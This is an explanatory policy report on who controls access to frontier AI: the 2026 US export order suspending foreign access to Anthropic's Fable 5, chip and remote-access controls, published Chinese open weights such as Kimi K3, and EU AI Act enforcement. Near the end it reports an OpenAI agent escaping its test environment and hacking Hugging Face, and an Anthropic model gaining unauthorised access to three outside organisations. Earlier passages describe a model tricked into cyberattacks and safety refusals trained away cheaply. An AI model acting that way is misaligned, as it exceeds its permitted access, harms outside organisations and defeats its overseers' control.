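Commerce could answer by pointing to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the replies. If enough access lets a rival copy much of what the model can do, access begins to resemble a transfer of the model. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct part of the source code from the object code, yet sharing object code is not a controlled release,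 because the deemed-export rule covers only source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable a controlled release.

That comparison is persuasive for a single user who asks a few questions, but weaker for a company that sends millions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. But the order did not distinguish between these users.

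Rozenshtein nonetheless finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns against assuming that judges would reject it, because US courts tend to defer to the government on national security. In March, commentators predicted that the Pentagon's supply-chain label would quickly fail in court, but it was still in force in June.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. The weakness of the order's legal theory did little to help foreign users, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it didn't comply, and it did so long before any judge could have ruled.

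### From chips to remote computing

US controls on AI began with hardware. The first Trump administration restricted sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls to the chips themselves, as FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) notes in calling for tighter rules. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and attributed this partly to export controls.

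The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further. It limited how many advanced chips most countries, including some American allies, could import, and for the first time it put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. In June 2026 the administration imposed a much wider control on two models without publishing a rule.

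Chip controls did not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia without importing chips, and BIS did not treat that as an export. BIS moved against the practice in November 2026 (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

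The November rule avoids the legal problem of the Anthropic letter. Commerce attached the licence to the chip, which is plainly an export, and made the licence depend on who will use the computing power. The rule weakens the sovereignty of the country that hosts the data centre. Malaysia keeps its full legal authority over the building, but the operator has to consider American rules before it accepts a Chinese customer.

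Congress has tried to give BIS direct power over remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. In late June the bill's sponsor, Lawler (2026), drafted a separate amendment that would add remote access to the export control act.

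Congress had still not changed the law by 8 December, when a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. According to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. A rule on renting chips would not clearly settle whether a foreigner who asks Fable a question is receiving an export.

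### Weaponised interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a state can use economic networks to coerce others. Global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

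Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, following American pressure and an EU order, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran lost much of its ability to trade.

The Anthropic case fits the chokepoint effect in some respects. A few American companies serve users almost everywhere, and one letter to one of them was enough to stop service in every country. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that companies and governments in allied states lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

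But the order was poorly targeted. SWIFT could disconnect named Iranian banks and leave the rest of the system running, whereas Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. The United States therefore cut off its own companies and agencies as well, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. The list of exempt organisations on 26 June was a step towards more selective restrictions. If developers start to verify who their customers are, a future government could cut off one country with little disruption to American users.

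Lutnick also asked nothing of any foreign government, and all of his conditions were for Anthropic. Farrell and Newman, by contrast, describe pressure on other states, as when the loss of SWIFT helped push Iran towards negotiations. The evidence supports a narrower claim than CEPA's conclusion that Washington has shown access to AI to be a lever of foreign policy. Washington can cut off access within hours, but nobody has yet used that power to extract a concession from an ally.

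There are signs of the panopticon effect too. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it has promised to share reports of misuse with US agencies. American officials will learn about some foreign users' activity that those users' own governments cannot see, though this is far less than receiving every user's questions.

Farrell and Newman's theory also assumes that users cannot easily leave the hub. In June they could to some extent, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working. But they lost access to the best available model, which matters most in fields such as cyber defence.

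### Allied reactions and the example of GPS

The cut-off weakened allies' cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order did not exempt Britain or any other ally. Some European lawmakers said Washington's "kill switch" showed why the EU must secure its own AI sovereignty, Sobhan reports.

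A similar worry about GPS led Europe to build Galileo. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that positions could be wrong by as much as 100 metres, while its own forces received an accurate one. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999. American officials objected at first, partly because Galileo's signals might interfere with military GPS, but the two sides agreed in 2004 to make the systems work together. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than seventeen years after the proposal.

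A European phone uses both GPS and Galileo at once, and its owner would hardly notice if one failed. Europe protected itself against losing GPS without giving it up. An app maker can do the same by building software that switches between AI suppliers, but only if the suppliers answer to different governments. A firm that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still depend on the US government.

AI also gives the supplier's government finer control than GPS does. A navigation satellite broadcasts to every receiver below it and has no way to identify them. The United States could degrade or jam the signal across a region, but not for one hospital or ministry. An AI company handles every request on machines it controls, usually from a customer with an account, so it could refuse one customer and still serve everyone else.

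### Whether such a power is worth its cost

The case for an emergency power is strongest when the danger is real and spreads quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that tricked an earlier Anthropic system into attacking about thirty organisations in 2025. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. A newer model without working safeguards could do more damage, much of it outside the United States. Only the developer and its home government can stop such a model everywhere within hours, and only while the weights remain secret.

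The law-firm partner Loveless makes a version of this argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Users lose a few weeks of service if the order proves mistaken, but wrongly delaying it could allow attacks that nobody can undo.

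Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, based on outside assessments and protected against political favouritism. The company complained that the June order did not follow a clear and fair process, set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. Such a process would help foreign users by making cut-offs rarer and more predictable. But it would still be an American process, and foreign users such as a hospital in Nairobi or a ministry in Paris would have no right to be heard in it.

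Critics argue that the order also weakened the security it was meant to protect. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift it. CEPA argues that defenders lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws, while attackers could turn to Chinese models with fewer safeguards. It expects allies to remember the episode when they choose suppliers, and it expects Chinese companies to benefit.

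CEPA gives no figures on customers who left, and a simple calculation suggests that many would stay. Suppose a European bank gains $10 million a year from using Fable instead of its next-best option, and a 19-day cut-off would cost it $5 million. If it expects one cut-off every five years, its average loss is $1 million a year. The bank should keep Fable, but it should also be willing to pay up to $1 million a year for a backup that would prevent the loss.

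An electricity grid operator that cannot safely go without its defences for 19 days, or a government that fears a cut-off during a dispute with Washington, has more reason to pay for a national system or accept a weaker model that nobody can withdraw. Each further cut-off would also raise the expected loss for other users and increase demand for alternatives, the most capable of which are Chinese open-weight models.

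## Why published model weights cannot be recalled

The US government could stop Fable everywhere in June 2026 because Anthropic could switch off every copy. No government can do that with Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched a month later. Moonshot has since published the weights, and other organisations can run the model on their own machines, as TechInformed notes. Anyone who has the weights can keep using them, whatever Moonshot or the Chinese or US government later decides.

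### What a regulator loses

A regulator that finds a fault in a closed model can press the developer to fix it, and the fix then reaches every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one.

The regulator may not know who has the old weights. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, an American company, built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

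Publication also weakens safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer of a closed model can add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters and train it further until it stops refusing. The House committees describe a case in which the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, fell from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

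Running a copy still requires a computer with enough memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes, so most users would have to rent a powerful server. Much smaller open-weight models can run on that laptop.

### What the law can still reach

Legal power over hosting platforms is the weakest of the means governments still have to restrict published weights. A government can order a website on its territory to delete a file of weights, which stops casual downloads from that site. But the order does not remove copies that people already have, and anyone with a copy can upload it to a server abroad.

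Governments can control the largest models more effectively through cloud providers, because few users own enough chips to run them. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the machines of US-based providers, so an American order to those providers would affect Airbnb. However, a provider that rents out machines may not know which model a customer is running, and the customer can move to a provider in another country. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the US government can use this form of control far more than Kenya's government can.

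Procurement rules work well for a government's own offices, since the government can decide what they use. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Governments can write similar terms into contracts with suppliers, but companies that don't sell to the state can ignore them.

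Governments have the most control over deployers, the businesses and public bodies that put a model to use. If the app's maker in the hypothetical Kenyan case moved to an open-weight model on a server in Nairobi, the server and its operator would both be in Kenya, and a Kenyan court could order the operator to switch it off. Kenya would have more control over the service than when the model ran in Ireland, though it still could not make the developer repair the model. This control depends on the deployer having a business to lose, and it does not extend to a criminal who hides the server or works from abroad.

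### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking ability. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

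ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the best closed models reached on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

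The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Evaluators gave the models initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks, in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
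| Best US closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 45 percent. The network also had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built-in route through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it access.

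Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker who can try many targets. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, 22 independent attempts on equally weak networks would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 British estimate that a full attempt on a simulated network costs about £65, though that estimate was for other models.

The comparison with closed models is also limited because the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks even though its safeguards were on.

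### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. For each major open-weight model, it counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

On this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because a downloaded model does not improve over time. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

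Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these estimates exclude unreleased closed models.

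A short lag can still mean a large difference in quality. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points when it launched in October, three fewer than the best closed model. By early December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the company's Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

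*Import AI 465* reports that AISI found the gap in hacking ability shrank during 2026 (Clark, 2026). By September, an American developer judged that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model held back from general release five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes another test, in which GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, exploiting the delay before fixes reach users.

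Raschka's figures also suggest that an export order can delay foreign access to similar capabilities only briefly. Washington blocked Fable 5 in June, but 148 days after Fable 5's launch, foreigners could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on the Progress Index. The index measures general performance rather than hacking alone, so Fable 5 may have kept its lead in hacking for longer.

### What states gain and lose

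A hospital in Nairobi that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers can keep using it through any dispute with Washington or Beijing. It can also test one version and stay with it, so that no update unexpectedly changes the answers. This gives a state that depends on foreign models more control in practice, provided it has its own machines and staff.

Every state, including the United States and China, also loses the ability to keep a dangerous capability out of its territory. Kenya could forbid its hospitals to use the model but could not stop a gang abroad from using it against them. The House committees point to South Korea, where someone breached several large banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A South Korean ban on DeepSeek would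 have done little to deter an attacker who was already breaking the law.

Countries do not share these gains and losses equally. A country with almost no computing capacity cannot run the published weights, so they give it little independence, but its hospitals and banks are as exposed to the risks as those of any other country.

### How Beijing and Washington can limit the gain

A state that wants to stay a few months behind the frontier needs someone to publish a new model every few months. At present, the publishers are mostly Chinese companies. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

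Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. But China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which gives Beijing a reason to let releases continue. If all open releases had stopped on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind the frontier a year later.

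The US government cannot delete anyone's copy of a Chinese model, but it can make Chinese models harder to use. A Kenyan software firm that supplies an American government contractor might have to remove them from its products. American cloud companies might stop hosting them, even for foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore find that open-weight models are both a more capable hedge and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

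US officials have also considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts American dealings with named foreign organisations. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says this would effectively block American access to their technology, but Zhipu's weights remain public even though the company is already on the list.

### The House chairmen's proposals

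On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, made 12 recommendations. Bot Mutiny reports that, with few exceptions, these would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models and contractors from using them in government work. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to keep the models out of high-risk functions. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" identifying the AI components in a product.

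The chairmen also asked President Trump to support an American alternative by giving developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and having agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

The committees mainly argue by comparing Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which was cheap and spread through rural America before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading open-model website over the preceding year. Semafor reports that Senator Tom Cotton, who wants to ban agencies and contractors from using the models, warns that developers could hide backdoors in the weights and that audits offer only limited assurance. The committees also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models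 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

The companies' evidence weakens the Huawei comparison. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb says most of its AI relies on American models and that it runs any Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026). Hosting a model locally can keep customer data from its developer, but it does not remove a hidden flaw in the model.

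Restrictions would also raise users' bills, since Moonshot's own service charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026) argues that American pressure will damage American innovation and competitiveness, though it appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in saying so.

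The proposed bans make the most sense for sensitive systems, where a hidden flaw could do great damage and the government can check compliance. They would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers don't follow procurement rules. The Trump administration has considered the milder step of making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. It hopes to discourage reliance on them without angering industry or Beijing, according to CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

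An earlier US review was more relaxed about open weights in general. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor the risks rather than restrict publication immediately, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA's *Recommendations* left open the option of later restrictions. The models NTIA considered were far less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

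### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control software that anyone can copy. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys at home and a weaker version with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

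Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters printed the program's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages into computers. In January 2000 the US government lifted most of its export controls on encryption.

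Export rules on AI models, like those on encryption, restrict law-abiding companies more than anyone else, and foreign developers can supply what American ones may not. The encryption rules also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using weak keys designed to comply with those rules. A rule that kept capable models from defenders but not from attackers could do similar harm.

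The comparison with PGP fails on cost and durability. One programmer could write PGP, it ran on a home computer, and a good encryption method stays useful for decades. A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, needs expensive chips and falls behind within months. Governments can therefore still slow the spread of new models by controlling chips or stopping domestic developers from publishing new weights.

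Encryption also mainly protects its users, although officials feared it would shelter criminals and spies. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders, and defenders have to fix the flaws before attackers use them.

Only the developer's home state can stop publication, and only before the weights are out. Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for eleven days after the model's launch. China could have blocked the release in that time, while Britain and the United States could only test the model and publish what they found.

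## How a state can bind a developer abroad, and how the developer can avoid it

China could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights because Moonshot is a Chinese company. A government without a frontier developer of its own can usually best influence these companies by controlling access to its market. India, for example, cannot order a Californian company to test a model, but it can forbid the company to sell an untested model to Indians.

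Japanese carmakers build to European safety standards because dealers in Europe may not sell a car that fails them. Such a rule is extraterritorial, since it applies to a foreign company, but European states enforce it at home and so do not need the police powers they lack in Japan.

A company that sells in a country usually has staff or bank accounts there, and it has future sales to lose. Clearview AI, which says it has no customers in the EU, had little at stake when Italy fined it.

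### What the EU requires of a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Californian developer in the Kenyan case has duties under the Act if it also sells to Europeans. Running servers in Ireland for Indian and Kenyan customers would probably not trigger those duties, which depend on where the company supplies the model.

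The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of these models must document certain information for the authorities or for firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content.

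Developers of models with "systemic risk", the potential for large-scale harm, have further duties. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this category.

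The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The risks the Commission names include cyberattacks, manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

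A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations using an eighth of the compute. The new model would fall below the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice it and designate it individually.

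A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting its model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, answers the regulator's questions and must resign if it believes the developer is breaking the Act. This gives European officials someone within reach to deal with, which Italy did not have in the Clearview case. Developers of free and open-source models do not need a representative unless the model carries systemic risk.

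The Act states these duties in general terms. The GPAI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, for example, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model and ten days to report a death. Signing the Code is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta has not signed. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way, and they can expect more questions.

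### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In 2026, the EU postponed other parts of the Act, but not these duties or powers.

The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI directly. Christoph expects this to avoid a weakness of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which authorities in 27 countries enforce unevenly. The AI Office usually begins by demanding documents. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw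 or recall the model. A developer can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office expected companies to have their documentation ready, to have a representative, and to have either signed the Code or found an equivalent way to comply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

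Two incidents from the summer have become the first hard case. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

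In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said of the Act, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore." He mentioned the power to recall models, which the Commission had not previously raised in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). But as of early December the Commission had not fined a GPAI developer or ordered a model off the market. It had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Unnamed sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said it was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January.

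Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover the incidents. Stanciuc's article gives the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk.

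Whether the exemption applies matters well beyond these two companies. If it does, EU authority begins only when a model goes on sale, and American law governs what happens in a Californian laboratory before then. If it does not, the AI Office has some authority over how developers that sell in Europe contain models not yet on sale there.

The AI Office also has a small staff for this work. Just over 40 of its more than 140 employees work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation that the supervision of general-purpose AI models alone should have at least 160 staff by 2030. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, says that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much compute they used. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to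 check these declarations.

A contested case could take years, judging by the EU's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. A frontier model would be far out of date by the end of a case that long.

### Comply, evade or leave

*AI regulation* models the contest between a state and a company as a game in which each anticipates the other's next move. A company facing a new rule can comply, evade it or leave the market, and the state can tolerate evasion or extend its reach.

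The model devised by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold has four possible outcomes within one country. The state may choose not to regulate, because the harm seems small or enforcement too expensive. Companies may adapt their products to comply. Some may evade the rules while others comply, if the state lacks the skill or political will to enforce them. Or companies may leave, as Google did when it withdrew its search engine from mainland China rather than censor results.

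A developer could evade the AI Act by understating a model's training compute or leaving a known danger out of its risk assessment. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can also avoid the duties lawfully by clearly excluding the EU from the places where others may distribute or use the model. If another firm still builds the model into a product for Europeans, that firm takes on the developer's duties, even though it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

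In an invented example, complying with a country's rules costs a company 200. Evading them costs 50, plus a fine of 300 if the regulator catches the company, which happens with probability *q*. The expected cost of evasion is therefore 50 + 300*q*. The table shows what the company would choose in a market worth 150 to it and in one worth 300.

| Probability of a fine | Expected cost of evasion | Market worth 150 | Market worth 300 |
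|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | Evades and keeps 10 | Evades and keeps 160 |
| 0.7 | 260 | Leaves | Complies and keeps 100 |

At *q* = 0.3, evading costs the company less than complying in either market. At *q* = 0.7, complying costs less, and the company complies in any market worth more than 200. It leaves the market worth 150 because either option would cost more than it earns there.

Tougher enforcement cannot make the company comply in the smaller market. The company evades the rules until *q* reaches one-third, and above that it leaves. A larger fine would make it leave at a lower *q*. A state cannot make a foreign company spend more on compliance than the company would lose by leaving, so the size of the market limits what the state can require.

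This also affects whether the state tolerates evasion. If the smaller country steps up enforcement, its hospitals lose the model, so it may prefer to tolerate the evasion. A company that expects this will evade from the start. The larger country's threat to enforce is more credible because the company will stay and comply.

A fine based on worldwide turnover does not solve the problem for a small state. If Europe accounted for a fifth of a developer's sales, a 3 percent fine would equal 15 percent of its annual European sales, and the developer would probably pay it and stay. If Kenya adopted the same rule but accounted for only a thousandth of sales, the fine would equal thirty years of Kenyan sales.

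The smaller country in the example could do better by making its rules cheaper to follow. If compliance cost 100 instead of 200, the company would comply once the chance of a fine rose above about 17 percent. The country could also act jointly with others. If three countries with markets worth 150 each adopted the same rule and accepted a single set of tests and documents, the company would pay 200 once to keep markets worth 450 in total.

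The example omits competition between developers. A company that leaves may permanently lose its customers to a rival, which makes leaving more expensive. A state can therefore demand more than its market size suggests if it has several good suppliers, and less if it depends on one model.

*AI regulation* also extends the model in two ways. In one, companies share their gains with states that regulate lightly. In the example, a company that evades at *q* = 0.3 saves 60 compared with complying. If it moves to a permissive country and passes on 20 of that in taxes and jobs, the country has a reason to keep its rules weak and refuse to help other states collect fines. This lowers *q* for everyone else.

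In the other extension, each government counts its rival's gain as its own loss. A state will hesitate to drive a developer out if it expects the developer to strengthen a rival. The developer's home government may also retaliate. Suppose stricter enforcement would secure compliance worth 70 to the regulating state but provoke tariffs that cost it 80. The state would be better off tolerating the evasion, even though its market is large enough to make the company comply.

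### Whether the EU's rules spread abroad

A large market's rules can influence how companies behave in other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through companies that find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make separate versions of their products. Apple, for example, moved its iPhones to USB-C charging ports worldwide after the EU required them. If AI followed this pattern, Kenya would get safer models without passing or enforcing its own law.

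Bradford's conditions include a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules and customers who cannot easily move. The EU meets these reasonably well, though the AI Office has yet to prove its capacity. The dispute over AI is mainly about her other condition, that companies cannot cheaply treat the European market separately.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers both how a state can bind a developer abroad and how the developer can avoid it. Christoph argues that AI developers can separate their markets cheaply, by selling the same model everywhere and giving only their European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. The GDPR, by contrast, led companies to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and they then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries.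 Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

Iradukunda argues that the Code already does this. Its safety measures apply to the model, not to the individual products that use it, and customising a model for each market is expensive. Signatories would therefore follow the Code worldwide.

Whether a duty imposed by one state also protects people in other countries probably depends on the duty. A developer has to protect its weights from theft wherever its customers are, because a stolen copy can do harm in any country. Safety training changes the weights, so it also reaches every user of that version. But a developer can apply a filter to European accounts alone, and it can report an incident to EU authorities without telling Kenya's.

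Even when a company can make separate versions for different countries, cost will not always lead it to do so. After the US export order, for example, Anthropic added a filter to Fable for users everywhere. But this is only one case, and the company was responding to its own government in a crisis.

Some companies have kept products out of Europe instead. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models there, citing legal uncertainty. Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. A company willing to go without European users for a time does not have to change the model for anyone else.

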